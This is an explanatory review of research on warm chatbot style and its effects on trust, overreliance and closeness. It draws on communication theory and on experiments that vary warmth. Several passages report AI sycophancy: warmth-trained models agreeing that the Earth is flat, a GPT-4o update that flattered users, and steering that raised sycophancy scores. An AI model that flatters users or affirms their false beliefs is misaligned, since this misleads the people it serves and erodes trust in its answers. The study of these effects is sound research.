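# Warm style in AI text and its effects on overreliance and perceived intimacy

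## Text conversation with people and with language models

Chatbots built on large language models, which are trained on human writing to generate text, often write warmly. They greet the user, praise the question, use emoji, express sympathy and end by offering more help. Researchers want to know whether this style changes how much people rely on the answers and whether it makes them feel close to the program. Much of the theory behind this research predates these chatbots and comes from social psychologists, who studied how people judge strangers, and communication researchers, who studied what happens when people get to know each other only through typed messages.

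In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot to help answer them. One question was which animals, apart from primates, were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The neutral chatbot named bottlenose dolphins. The warm chatbot gave the same answer, but opened with "Amazing question!", added emoji and emotional words, and closed with an offer to explore the topic further together. They made the warm text by rewriting the neutral text so that only the style would differ.

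The extra words contain no information about dolphins, but they could make the program seem friendly, and a reader who finds it friendly might believe the answer more readily or not bother to check it. The compliment might also please the reader, who after many such exchanges might start to look forward to the next one. The effect on belief matters most when the answer is wrong, and Yazan and colleagues gave every participant wrong answers to half of the questions. The wrong answer to the mirror question was Asian elephants, and its warm version included the same compliment.

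In this field, warmth is the impression that a source is friendly and means well. A warmth marker is a feature of a text that tends to create that impression, such as a greeting, praise, an emoji or a statement of sympathy. In one experiment that used a seven-point scale, participants gave the warm chatbot an average warmth rating of 5.66. The neutral chatbot averaged 4.78, which is also above the midpoint, so the experiment compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one.

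In the dolphin example, the tone changes but the stance, meaning the position a reply takes on the user's claim or conduct, stays the same. Tone and stance can also change together. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) shows two replies to a user who feels low and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake. A version with extra training for warmth offers sympathy and then agrees that the Earth is flat. A reader who believes the second reply may be responding to its friendliness, its agreement or both, and an experiment that varies tone and stance together cannot separate their effects.

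### Lean channels

A lean channel is a medium, such as plain text, that carries few social cues because face, voice and gesture are missing. The contrast between rich and lean media comes from media richness theory, which Daft and Lengel developed in the 1980s to explain which media suit which decisions in organisations. Walther (2012), in *Theories of Computer-Mediated Communication and Interpersonal Relations*, lists the four things that make a medium rich in their theory: the number of cue systems it carries, the speed of feedback, the use of natural language, and the ability to address a message to a particular person. A chatbot is lean only in its number of cue systems, since the user cannot see or hear anyone. It is rich by the other three criteria because it replies within seconds, in ordinary language, to the individual user. Walther also notes that the theory has done poorly in empirical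 tests, even inside organisations, so the term "lean" is more useful than the theory's predictions.

Early researchers expected text to be impersonal, mainly because of social presence theory, which Short, Williams and Christie published in 1976 from work on teleconferencing. Social presence is the degree to which the other person, and the relationship with that person, stands out in an interaction. Walther and Burgoon (1992), in *Relational Communication in Computer-Mediated Interaction*, explain the theory's reasoning. Media differ in how much facial expression, gaze, posture, dress and voice they convey. The less a medium conveys, the less attention its users pay to the other person's presence, and the more impersonal their messages become. The theory therefore ranks typed text near the bottom for social presence.

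Sproull and Kiesler reached a similar conclusion in the 1980s with a different argument. People use social context cues, such as the setting of a meeting, a person's clothes or a frown, to work out who has status and how to behave. Without these cues, they argued, people become more absorbed in themselves, defer less to their superiors and insult each other more. In 1987, Culnan and Markus grouped these theories under the name "cues filtered out" and identified three assumptions behind them: technology removes cues that people have face to face, different media remove different cues, and replacing a face-to-face meeting with a medium changes people's feelings and their relations with each other in predictable ways.

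If tone of voice and facial expression convey all the warmth in a conversation and words convey only content, a chatbot could hardly seem warm, and reading "Amazing question!" on a screen should leave a person more or less unmoved.

Many early experiments supported the theory, but other results did not fit it. Some studies found text communication impersonal and hostile, while others found warm personal relations (Walther, 1995). Walther and Burgoon attributed part of the conflict to time. Typing is slow and laboratory sessions were short, so the text groups exchanged fewer messages than the face-to-face groups. This difference disappeared when researchers removed the time limit, and field studies of people who used text for longer periods found more social and emotional content than the laboratory studies had. Measurement was also a problem, because observers often coded the face-to-face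 groups from transcripts alone, which left out any scowl or bored look that might have made those groups seem less friendly.

Text can also convey more about a relationship than the theory allowed. Walther and Burgoon list relationship cues that remain available in plain text: forms of address, self-disclosure (telling a partner personal things about oneself), deliberate misspellings, punctuation, capital letters, typed noises such as "hmmm", and small icons. Several of these now appear in chatbot replies. Walther's alternative, social information processing theory, holds that people put their relational messages into words and need more time to convey them. He reports that by 2012 most researchers had given up the view that text is inherently worse than other media at conveying the presence of another person.

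The delay Walther describes comes partly from the effort of typing, which does not constrain a language model. Its first reply can contain a greeting, a compliment, sympathy and an invitation to continue. It is unclear whether this speeds up the process he described among people, because his theory is about two parties who gradually learn about each other, and a compliment given to every user reveals very little.

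### Warmth and competence

In *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (2007), Fiske, Cuddy and Glick set out social psychology's standard account of how people judge others, including strangers, arguing that they do so mainly on warmth and competence. Warmth concerns intent, including friendliness, sincerity and helpfulness, while competence concerns ability, including intelligence, skill and effectiveness. In one line of research that they review, the two dimensions accounted for 82% of the variance in how people perceived everyday social behaviour. The stereotype content model applies the same dimensions to groups. In every society in their survey, people saw the rich as competent but cold, and older people as warm but less competent.

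Fiske and colleagues argue that people judge warmth before competence because a stranger's intentions matter more to survival than the stranger's ability to carry them out. They cite experiments in which people recognised words about warmth faster than words about competence. In another experiment, people who saw faces for a tenth of a second judged trustworthiness more reliably than other traits.

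The model places trustworthiness under warmth, but it means trust in someone's intentions. Whether to believe a chatbot about whether dolphins or elephants came first depends on how knowledgeable it seems, which the model places under competence. Friendliness can therefore make a fact more believable only if seeming warm also makes the chatbot seem more competent. Fiske and colleagues report that when people judge individuals, ratings of warmth and competence do tend to rise together, though only modestly, which psychologists call a halo effect.

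However, they also found that people treat friendly behaviour as weak evidence of character, because even an unkind person can be pleasant when it pays, while a single mean act counts heavily. If users reason about chatbots this way, a routine compliment should do little to impress them. *Extracting the Evaluations of Stereotypes* describes a later refinement that divides warmth into morality (honest, sincere) and sociability (friendly, likeable), and morality has more influence on the overall impression. This is another reason to doubt that a friendly style impresses users much, since it is hard to see how an emoji, which is a sign of sociability, could also be a sign of honesty.

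Researchers now apply the model to machines. *From tools to thieves* (2025) notes that people judge robots and other technologies on the same two dimensions, and cites a finding that people rely more on AI that they see as warm. Ibrahim and colleagues draw on the model to define a warm language model as one whose output leads users to infer good intentions. This definition does not require the language model to have intentions.

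### How a language model acquires its tone

Developers first train a model to predict text from a huge body of human writing, and the model picks up the styles in it. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that it picks up combinations of habits too. People who want to seem warm also tend to soften bad news and avoid contradiction, so training a model to use friendlier wording may also make it more evasive. After this first stage, developers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) describe a simple form of fine-tuning in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, an earlier version of the same study. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote each chatbot reply to be warmer while keeping its content, and trained five models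 on the results. Companies use related methods to give their products a character, but the details vary and outsiders know little about them.

User ratings also shape tone. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, and added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal, a score that training pushes a model to increase. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's description of the updated model's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI withdrew the update, and its early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem. In a follow-up statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI explained that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, affirm or flatter a user beyond what the facts support.

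Votes on LMArena, a public comparison site now called Arena, suggest why ratings might push in this direction. The site shows people replies from two models and asks which is better. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used a language model to sort the replies by tone and estimated how much tone contributed to winning. A very positive tone had a weight of +0.042 and a neutral tone −0.046, while the number of emoji had almost no weight. The estimate adjusted only for tone and emoji, so the cheerful replies may have won partly because they were longer or better laid out.

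### From wording to attachment

The concern about warm chatbots rests on a chain of claims:

1. Warm wording gives the reader an impression of warmth.
2. People form this impression of a program as well as of a person.
3. The impression raises their trust in the program and their agreement with it.
4. It makes the program's praise welcome.
5. It produces perceived intimacy, a sense of closeness to the conversation partner, and with repetition it produces attachment, a lasting bond that shows itself in such signs as distress at separation.

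The older theories cover only parts of this chain. Social presence theory and its rivals deal with how warm and involved people feel towards each other across a medium. The stereotype content model deals with impressions and the emotions and treatment that follow, such as pity or help. None of these theories was developed to test whether someone would accept a wrong fact from a friendly source. Predictions about reliance on chatbots are inferences from them, so if a prediction fails, the inference may be wrong rather than the theory.

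Such predictions also need to distinguish trust, reliance and overreliance. Trust is a user's attitude towards a system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is following the system's answer or advice when making a decision, and overreliance is accepting its answer when it is wrong. Telling a researcher that chatbots are dependable expresses trust. A user who wrongly picks Asian elephants because the chatbot did is overrelying on it, and may do so without much trust because checking takes time.

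Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, provide early figures for several of the claims at once. They instructed a chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and, separately, minimal, medium or maximal competence. Fifty-eight people, most of them young, talked to every combination and rated each on seven-point scales. Going from minimal to maximal warmth had these effects on the ratings:

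| Rating | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Warmth | +2.83 |
| Human-likeness | +1.31 |
| Closeness | +0.76 |
| Trust | +0.60 |
| Competence | +0.40 |

The wording clearly created the impression of warmth. Its effect on trust was about a fifth as large, and the small rise in rated competence looks like the halo effect. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.31 points, far more than the wording did. This seems to conflict with *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), which cites earlier work saying that warmth influences trust in AI more than competence does. The range of competence tested may matter here, because the least competent chatbot was incompetent by design, and a large drop in quality will outweigh most other factors.

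Nearly all of the gain in trust came between minimal and medium warmth, with no detectable gain beyond that. A chatbot that is already friendly may therefore gain little trust by becoming effusive. Kadambi and colleagues collected ratings after every two exchanges, and no participant had to act on an answer, so the study measured trust and momentary closeness but did not test reliance or attachment.

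## What makes a text sound warm, and how it is measured

Telling a chatbot to be warm leaves the wording to the model, so researchers who want more control choose the warmth markers themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to use more empathy, inclusive pronouns, informal language and validation. The assistant in *Personalized to Persuade* used greetings, praise and emoji. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested a chatbot that complimented people on their opinions about driverless cars. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, collected examples of human-like chatbot language from earlier research, and many of these are also friendly. The examples below come from these studies and the mirror-test experiment, except the inclusive pronoun example, which is invented.

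| Marker | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | "Hi there!" | Sun and Wang |
| Praise of the question | "Amazing question!" | Yazan and colleagues |
| Emoji | One after the opening sentence, another after the last bullet point | *Personalized to Persuade* |
| Sympathy | "I'm so sorry to hear you're feeling that way!" | Ibrahim and colleagues |
| Inclusive pronoun | "Let's find out where our recipe went wrong." | Invented |
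| Informal register | "Oh, hey! So, for Levaquin" (an antibiotic) | Cheng and colleagues |
| Validation | "I completely understand why safety matters to you." | Sun and Wang |
| Claim of feeling | "I'm so glad you shared such a well-reasoned perspective" | Sun and Wang |
| Offer to continue | "Got any other questions?" | Cheng and colleagues |

Markers of warmth do not always make a text seem warm. *Personalized to Persuade* cites research in which smiling emoticons in formal messages made the writer seem less competent and no warmer. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, one participant who compared chatbot replies disliked the AI "implying that it's sorry since they do not feel things". Counting markers is therefore a poor substitute for asking readers how warm a text seems.

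### Telling tone apart from agreement, human-likeness and engagement

AI text with a warm tone often also agrees with the user, claims to be like a person, and pays close attention to what the user said. An experiment on warmth needs to separate the effects of all four.

Suppose a user writes that their sister has not invited them to her wedding, that they will never speak to her again, and that they want help writing a message to tell her so. The chatbot could reply in any of these ways, all invented here:

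| Reply | Tone | Stance on cutting her off | Claims to be like a person | Engages with the details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry, that must hurt. I'd rather not write this, because you might regret it." | Warm | Against | Slightly | Slightly |
| "Correct. Cut her off." | Curt | For | No | No |
| "What a brave decision!" | Warm | For | No | No |
| "My brother did the same to me." | Neutral | None | Yes | Slightly |
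| "Did she say why, and did she invite your parents?" | Neutral | None | No | Yes |

The warm refusal is the most sympathetic reply in the table, yet it goes against the user's wishes. The curt agreement has no warmth markers but could still be sycophantic, since the chatbot has heard only one side of the quarrel. "What a brave decision!" is harder to classify because the compliment also endorses the decision, so removing the warmth would also change the stance. "Amazing question!" does not have this problem, because a question makes no claim for the compliment to endorse.

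Sun and Wang built an experiment around this distinction. They assigned 224 people to one of four versions of a chatbot. The chatbot either shifted towards the user's opinion of driverless cars or kept to a balanced view, and either complimented the user or stayed neutral in tone. Shifting towards the user's opinion raised trust when the tone was neutral but lowered it when the chatbot also complimented them. However, the experiment did not fully separate compliments from agreement. The complimentary version could tell a worried participant that their concern was a sign of a responsible consumer, which is partly a judgement about the opinion itself.

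*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire that separately measures three parts of sycophancy as users perceive it, namely uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (grovelling) and excitement. In one experiment, people rated chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy. The two kinds differed by 2.17 standard deviations in uncritical agreement but by only 0.46 in excitement, so a chatbot can become much more agreeable without seeming much more enthusiastic. Trust was higher where people saw more excitement (correlations of about 0.25), lower where they saw more obsequiousness (−0.26 and −0.34), and almost unrelated to uncritical agreement. The same people rated both trust and sycophancy, and someone who already trusts a chatbot may be more inclined to see its manner as enthusiasm than as grovelling.

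Human-likeness overlaps with warmth but is not the same. Cheng and colleagues quote a model that, when a user asked its age, replied "i am 30 years old", which is a false claim to be human but isn't friendly. Another model, asked how it was, answered that it was an AI without feelings but was there to help, which is friendly and claims nothing human. Across the chatbot replies they analysed, human-like tone had a correlation of 0.45 with warmth and 0.87 with social closeness, which is how much a text reads like the words of a friend or partner. Sympathy is both warm and human-like, because "I'm so sorry" is kind and, taken literally, reports a feeling.

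Engaging with the user can make an assistant seem warmer, even without friendly language. In *Personalized to Persuade*, some participants had an assistant that explained a flood-protection budget through their own job, studies or hobbies. When the assistant used no greetings, praise or emoji, this tailoring raised its average warmth rating from 4.24 to 4.73 on a seven-point scale. Tailoring made little difference when the assistant did use them (5.37 and 5.46). Mentioning a person's job is a shallow form of engagement, and the experiment did not test whether a reply that builds on what the user has just said would seem warmer still.

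### Four ways to vary warmth

The most controlled method is to write the answers in advance, with a warm and a neutral version of each, so that everyone in a given condition sees the same text. Yazan and colleagues did this for both right and wrong answers, and edited the warm versions to share the same opening and closing. The greeting and closing offer still added words to the warm versions, and an offer to explore the topic further might affect whether people look elsewhere for information. Participants could also continue the conversation with a live chatbot, whose replies the researchers had not scripted, but on any one question more than three-quarters sent no message.

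Prompting means giving the model written instructions that it follows throughout the conversation. This allows a real exchange but leaves much of the wording to the model. *Personalized to Persuade* limited this freedom with a template. The assistant had to use the same arguments in every condition, and the warm version opened with one of three fixed greetings and chose its emoji from a list. When the assistant did not tailor its explanations, answers averaged about 98 words with or without warmth, but their readability differed. The Flesch scale measures readability from the length of words and sentences, with higher scores for easier text. The untailored answers scored 33.9 when they were warm and 26.4 when they were not. Readers might respond to the easier text as well as to its friendliness.

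Users can also undo a style set by a prompt. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, simulated users who asked a chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation, for example to "act more like a tool". Models whose style came from a prompt moved by about four points on a ten-point scale. In an experiment lasting weeks, some participants might in effect leave their assigned condition by making such requests.

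Fine-tuning trains a model to write in a warm style without instructions. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen warm rewrites with the original replies to check that the rewriting had worked. They also rewrote refusals, so their models were trained on warm refusals too. The models' warmth scores rose steeply over the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the versions from the second pass.

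The warm-trained models' replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877 for the original models. They also affirmed users' mistaken beliefs more often, even though the rewriting was supposed to change only the style. To test whether any retraining would have this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). This did not produce the same consistent loss of accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that the cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in ways other than warmth.

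The fourth method changes the model's internal calculations while it writes. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and λ is a multiplier that sets the steering strength. A λ of zero leaves the model unchanged, a positive value pushes it towards the chosen behaviour and a negative value pushes it away.

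Kirk and colleagues trained a vector for Llama-3.1-70B on nearly 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided one. Training changed only the vector, so that adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. Raising λ, the vector's multiplier, by one unit raised the model's relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale, while an equivalent change in written instructions raised GPT-4o's score by only 0.78 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 1.83. The steered model's manner hardly changed when simulated users asked for a different one, although the researchers tested this at a stronger setting (λ = ±1.5) than any they used in their two main trials (at most ±1).

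The steering vector controls more than warmth. Relationship-seeking, as Kirk and colleagues define it, combines a sociable tone with humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user, so the vector changes human-likeness by design. It also changed the model's stance, raising its score on a sycophancy test from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5. For λ between −1 and +1, scores on most of the other tests, which covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, stayed within 2 to 5% of the unsteered model's. The researchers later found that the relationship-seeking versions increased attachment, but the cause could have been the tone, the claims of experience, the agreement or some mixture of them.

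### Three ways to measure warmth

The most direct measure is a rating scale. In both experiments, Yazan's team asked participants how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that the answers were warm, friendly, kind and enthusiastic, and averaged the four ratings. People who agreed with one item tended to agree with the others, which suggests that the items measure a single impression. No item covers whether the chatbot seemed honest or sincere, so the scale measures the sociable side of warmth better than the moral side. Kirk and colleagues used a broader six-item scale that included cold to warm, unsociable to sociable, robot-like to human-like, and tool to friend. This scale suits a study of relationship-seeking, but a high score could come from human-likeness as much as from warmth.

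Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers who need thousands of scores often have another model rate each reply using a rubric, a written description of what each score means. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. A model's judgement may differ from a person's, but they also had 297 people rate conversations with the steered model, and those ratings rose linearly with λ. This suggests that people can perceive what the vector changes, at least in that model.

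A third measure needs no judge. Cheng and colleagues created SocioT, a family of scores that use a language model's sense of which words usually go together. SocioT Warmth, the version that Ibrahim and colleagues used to track their training, asks whether a text is more likely to follow "The friend said" or "The enemy said". For a text s, the score is:

T(s) = log [ P₊(s) / P₋(s) ]

P₊(s) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_w P(w + s₃₀₀)

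In the second line, w is one of four warm openings ("The friend said", "The lover said", "The mentor said" and "The idol said"), and s₃₀₀ is the first 300 characters of the text. P(w + s₃₀₀) is the probability that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, assigns to the opening followed by those characters. The formula sums the probabilities for the four openings and averages that sum over n = 100 repetitions. P₋(s) is the same quantity for four cold openings, which use "stranger", "enemy", "examiner" and "dictator" instead.

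If the text is 8% more probable with the warm openings than with the cold ones, the ratio is 1.08 and the score is about 0.08. Equal probabilities give a score of zero. As written, the formula also includes how common each opening is by itself, which shifts every score. The difference between two texts' scores is therefore more informative than how far either score is from zero.

To check the scores, four students who knew the project judged whether texts came from a warm or a cold source. They agreed moderately well, and the texts that most of them called warm had higher scores on average. Ibrahim and colleagues separately confirmed that people found their trained models' output warmer. Cheng and colleagues also found that warm-scoring texts used "you" and other personal pronouns more often and had a more positive tone, while cold-scoring texts had longer words and sentences and more articles.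 A reply can therefore score as fairly warm without a greeting or an emoji.

The metric covers only the first 300 characters of a reply. The warm models' replies average 734 characters, and at that length it leaves out more than half of the text, including any offer to continue at the end. It also works only in English and reflects the American usage in GPT-2's training data.

### How warm a "neutral" chatbot is

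An experiment can detect an effect of warmth only if its two chatbots differ enough in warmth, and the difference is often modest. Yazan and colleagues gave their neutral chatbot no instructions about style because they considered GPT-4.1 fairly neutral by default, but participants rated its warmth 4.78 out of 7. In *Personalized to Persuade*, the neutral assistants averaged 4.49 and the warm ones 5.41. In both experiments, the warm and neutral chatbots were about 0.9 points apart. Kadambi and colleagues, who instructed their coldest chatbot to show as little warmth as possible, got a difference of 2.83.

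In Kadambi and colleagues' data, trust rose by about a fifth as much as warmth, so a 0.9-point gap in warmth would raise trust by roughly 0.2 points. *Personalized to Persuade* could easily have missed an effect of that size, because even with 407 participants, its margin of error for the effect of warmth on trust was about 0.3 points in either direction. The true effect might be smaller still, since most of the gain in trust that Kadambi and colleagues found came at the lower end of the warmth range, which neutral chatbots have already passed. To explain why it found no effect on trust, Yazan's team similarly suggests that the neutral assistants may already have been warm enough.

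Chatbots have also become more relationship-seeking by default. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers, and had GPT-4.1 score one reply to each prompt for relationship-seeking. The average score rose by 0.95 points a year on the ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). Without any steering, the median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as the Llama model steered toward relationship-seeking at λ = 0.28.

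The prompts came from the set the researchers wrote to test relationship-seeking, and some involved users looking for emotional support, so the increase may be smaller for everyday requests such as fixing a spreadsheet. The scores also don't separate the ingredients of warmth, so the newer models might use more friendly phrases, claim to have feelings more often, or both. An experiment that uses a 2025 model's default style as its neutral condition probably starts from a warmer baseline than one that used a 2023 model. A smaller effect in the newer experiment would therefore not show that people have become less responsive to warmth.

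## How people judge someone they know only through text

Social information processing theory explains how people who exchange only typed messages come to know and like each other. Walther published it in 1992 in response to the view that text is impersonal. It is different from Salancik and Pfeffer's 1978 theory of the same name, which is about how employees' attitudes to their work depend on what they hear from the people around them.

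### Walther's premises

Walther's theory starts from the assumption that people want to form an impression of their partner and get on with them, whatever the medium. Two colleagues who work together by e-mail will start to wonder about each other even if their job only requires them to exchange sales figures.

People satisfy this motive with whatever cues the medium leaves them. The colleagues can't see or hear each other, so they notice wording and timing, such as how quickly the other person answers a worried message. They also put into words what they would convey by face and voice in person. Someone who would nod and smile in a meeting might type "Good point, I'd missed that." Walther gives the content and style of the language a larger part than emoticons, although many readers have taken this premise to be about emoticons.

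The last premise is that forming an impression takes longer through text than face to face. Walther admits that the theory is not clear about why. One possible reason is that words alone convey less than words with a face and a voice, so an hour of typed chat gives less social information than an hour of talk. Another is that hours or days can pass between e-mails. The first reason applies to chatbots, because their replies consist only of words, but the second mostly does not, because they answer within seconds.

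Walther and Burgoon tested whether relations between people who communicate by computer become more positive over time. They had 96 people work in groups of three on three tasks over several weeks, with some groups meeting by computer and others face to face. Relations in the computer groups became more positive on several measures and approached those in the face-to-face groups.

### Expressing liking in words

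Walther, Loh and Granka (2005) first tested the premise about wording directly in *Let me count the ways*. Pairs of people discussed a controversial issue, either face to face or by live computer chat. The researchers had privately told one member of each pair to be more friendly or less friendly, in any way that person chose. The other member, unaware of this, later rated how much affection and involvement the partner had shown. The researchers then identified which behaviours went with high and low ratings.

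Friendliness came across just as well in chat as in person, but through different cues. In person, tone of voice influenced friendliness ratings most, followed by facial and body movements, while word choice had no significant influence. In chat, several kinds of wording influenced the ratings, and together they explained at least as much of the variation as voice and body did in person.

The result supports Walther's claim that people can put into words what they would otherwise show. It also suggests a limit to the time premise. Getting to know someone through text may be slow, but people noticed deliberate friendliness within one typed conversation.

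Walther's review describes another dispute, over whether text written to be read differs from transcribed speech. Epley and Kruger (2005) led interviewers to expect a partner who was intelligent or unintelligent, or outgoing or shy. Some interviewers spoke to a real person, while others typed their questions and received transcripts of answers spoken to a different interviewer. The false expectations faded in the spoken interviews but persisted in the typed ones, which seemed to show that text gives readers too little information to correct a first impression.

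Walther, DeAndrea and Tong (2010) objected that people choose their words differently when they know they are writing. They repeated the experiment with interviewees who typed their own answers. Interviewees came across as more intelligent by text than by voice, and impressions changed with the number of remarks exchanged. Chatbot replies resemble the answers in the second experiment more than those in the first, because the model generates them as text for a reader who cannot hear or see anyone.

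### Narrow but intense impressions

Even when text conveys friendliness well, the overall impression may differ from one formed in person. Hancock and Dunham (2001), in *Impression Formation in Computer-Mediated Communication Revisited*, had 80 people talk to a partner face to face or by live text and then rate the partner's personality. Impressions formed through text had less breadth, meaning they covered less of the partner's personality, but more intensity, meaning people attributed traits more strongly. After a typed conversation, for example, someone might call a partner extremely outgoing but have no idea whether they are tidy or anxious.

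Readers may make too much of the few cues they have. Walther built this idea into his hyperpersonal model, which describes how people met through text can come to seem closer than people met in person.

Impressions formed through text can be intense and still accurate. Boucher, Hancock and Dunham (2008), in *Interpersonal Sensitivity in Computer-Mediated and Face-to-Face Conversations*, adapted a method in which both partners answer the same 13 questions about themselves, about each other, and about how they think the other sees them. Comparing their answers shows how well each person reads the other. Accuracy was about the same in text as in person, but the pairs who typed divided more sharply into a dominant and a subordinate partner. This is hard to reconcile with the older view that text hides differences in status.

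### Smileys and emoji at work

*The Dark Side of a Smiley* (Glikson, Cheshin and van Kleef, 2018) tested whether emoticons in a written message work like a smile. In the first experiment, 203 students in Amsterdam imagined joining an international project team. Each student saw one introduction from a new teammate, either a photograph of a neutral or smiling face or a short message from "Alex" with or without two smileys. The students then rated the teammate's warmth and competence. The table gives the differences in ratings, measured in standard deviations.

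| Comparison | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling photograph against neutral photograph | +1.30 | +0.62 |
| Message with smileys against message without | +0.52 | −0.73 |

The smile made Alex seem warmer and more competent, but the smileys made Alex seem less competent, and their effect on warmth just missed statistical significance (p = .058). In a later experiment, people were also less willing to share information with the writer because the writer seemed less competent.

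The researchers had chosen two smileys after a pilot study in which 171 people read a similar e-mail with zero to four smileys. One smiley changed how appropriate readers thought the e-mail was, and adding a second made no detectable difference. But one smiley was easy to miss, since 14% of the people who received it reported seeing none.

To explain why smileys can hurt the sender, Glikson and colleagues drew on van Kleef's theory of emotions as social information, which holds that showing an emotion is more likely to hurt a person when others think it is out of place. Their third experiment seemed to confirm this, though it had only 85 participants. Smileys lowered perceived competence in a formal work setting and raised perceived warmth in an informal one.

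Lai and Mayiwar (2023), in *The Dark Versus Bright Side of a Smiley*, repeated the original smiley experiment with 847 participants and a preregistered plan. Smileys made writers seem warmer but less competent in both formal and informal settings. FORRT's *The Dark Side of a Smiley*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists the outcome as a failure, but only part of the original result failed. The drop in perceived competence held up in a much larger sample, but it no longer depended on formality, which removes the best evidence that the harm comes from using a smiley in the wrong place. The replication also suggests that the effect on warmth is real, so adding a smiley probably makes a writer seem somewhat warmer and less competent.

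In a more recent study reported by Nautilus (2026), psychologists at the University of Ottawa paired positive, negative and neutral work messages with a positive emoji, a negative one or none. People rated messages without emoji as more appropriate and their senders as more competent, which is consistent with the earlier findings on competence.

People in real workplaces may be more forgiving than participants in experiments of this kind. *Content Analysis of Emoji and Emoticon Use in Clinical Texting Systems* examined messages between hospital clinicians and found no exchange in which an emoji or emoticon caused a misunderstanding or other trouble. It also cites an experiment in which men rated workplace leaders who used emoji as more likeable and effective, while women rated them as less effective. Clinicians who text each other often already know each other, which could matter. In comments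 published by Ben-Gurion University, Glikson argued that a smiley can replace a smile only between people who already know each other.

### Predictions for chatbots

Applied to chatbots, these theories and experiments suggest three things:

1. A few warmth markers should change the impression a great deal, because a reader has little else to go on.
2. The impression should be strong but thin. A user might be sure that the chatbot is friendly and have little idea of its other qualities.
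3. Markers that do not suit the setting should backfire and make the chatbot seem less competent.

The first two are inferences, because Walther wrote about people, and Hancock and Dunham compared two ways of talking to a person. The third is closest to what the theorists predicted. Glikson and colleagues expected smileys to backfire in formal settings, but they too had human writers in mind. After the failed replication, it seems safer to make the weaker claim that emoji might lower a chatbot's perceived competence in any setting.

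Signalling theory gives a reason to doubt the first prediction. Walther's review describes how Donath applied the theory to online text in 1999. Some signals are hard to fake, while others are claims anyone can type, such as a false age, and readers should trust the easily faked ones less. A greeting from a language model is about as easy to fake as a signal can be. Walther replies that some qualities show reliably in text, since a person can hardly be funny in writing without being funny. A chatbot's jokes may therefore be better evidence that it is witty than its compliments are that it means well.

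### Warmth, competence and empathy in a chatbot

The experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, published in April 2026, bears on all three predictions. Participants rated each version after only two replies of at most eight sentences each, yet they rated the warmest version 2.83 points warmer than the coldest. This supports the first prediction and suggests that people form an impression of warmth very quickly.

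The study's design probably enlarged the difference. Each person encountered all nine combinations of warmth and competence, so a friendly version could seem friendlier after a cold one, and being asked repeatedly about warmth drew people's attention to it. In ordinary use, people may never think about a chatbot's manner, although a researcher quoted by Northeastern University (2026) argued that an assistant's personality affects trust even when the user does not notice it.

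The instructions also changed the chatbot's whole manner, so the result does not isolate the effect of a few markers. Experiments with fixed markers are a better guide to that effect. The greeting, praise and emoji in *Personalized to Persuade* raised warmth by about 0.9 points, a substantial change for so little text.

A second group of 57 people talked to a chatbot that varied in two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy means working out what another person thinks or feels, and affective empathy means sharing the feeling. The table shows how the ratings changed on a seven-point scale as each trait went from minimal to maximal.

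| Trait varied | Trust | Closeness | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +0.60 | +0.76 | +1.31 |
| Competence | +2.31 | +0.41 | No reliable change |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.24 | +0.37 |
| Affective empathy | No reliable change | +0.27 | +0.49 |

People felt slightly closer to a chatbot that seemed to share their feelings, and saw it as slightly more human, but they did not trust it more. Expressions of sympathy such as "I'm so sorry" may therefore make users feel closer to a chatbot without making its next answer more believable.

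The effect of cognitive empathy on trust is harder to interpret. Going from minimal to maximal cognitive empathy raised the chatbot's rating for understanding the user by only 0.31 points, but its competence rating by 0.80. Participants may have trusted it more simply because it seemed more capable.

Changing one of the chatbot's traits also affected ratings of its other traits. Raising its warmth increased the sense that it shared the user's feelings by 1.68 points, while instructions written to produce affective empathy increased it by only 0.90. Even with its instructions about friendliness unchanged, making the chatbot more competent raised its warmth rating by 0.86 points, about twice as much as making it warmer raised its competence rating.

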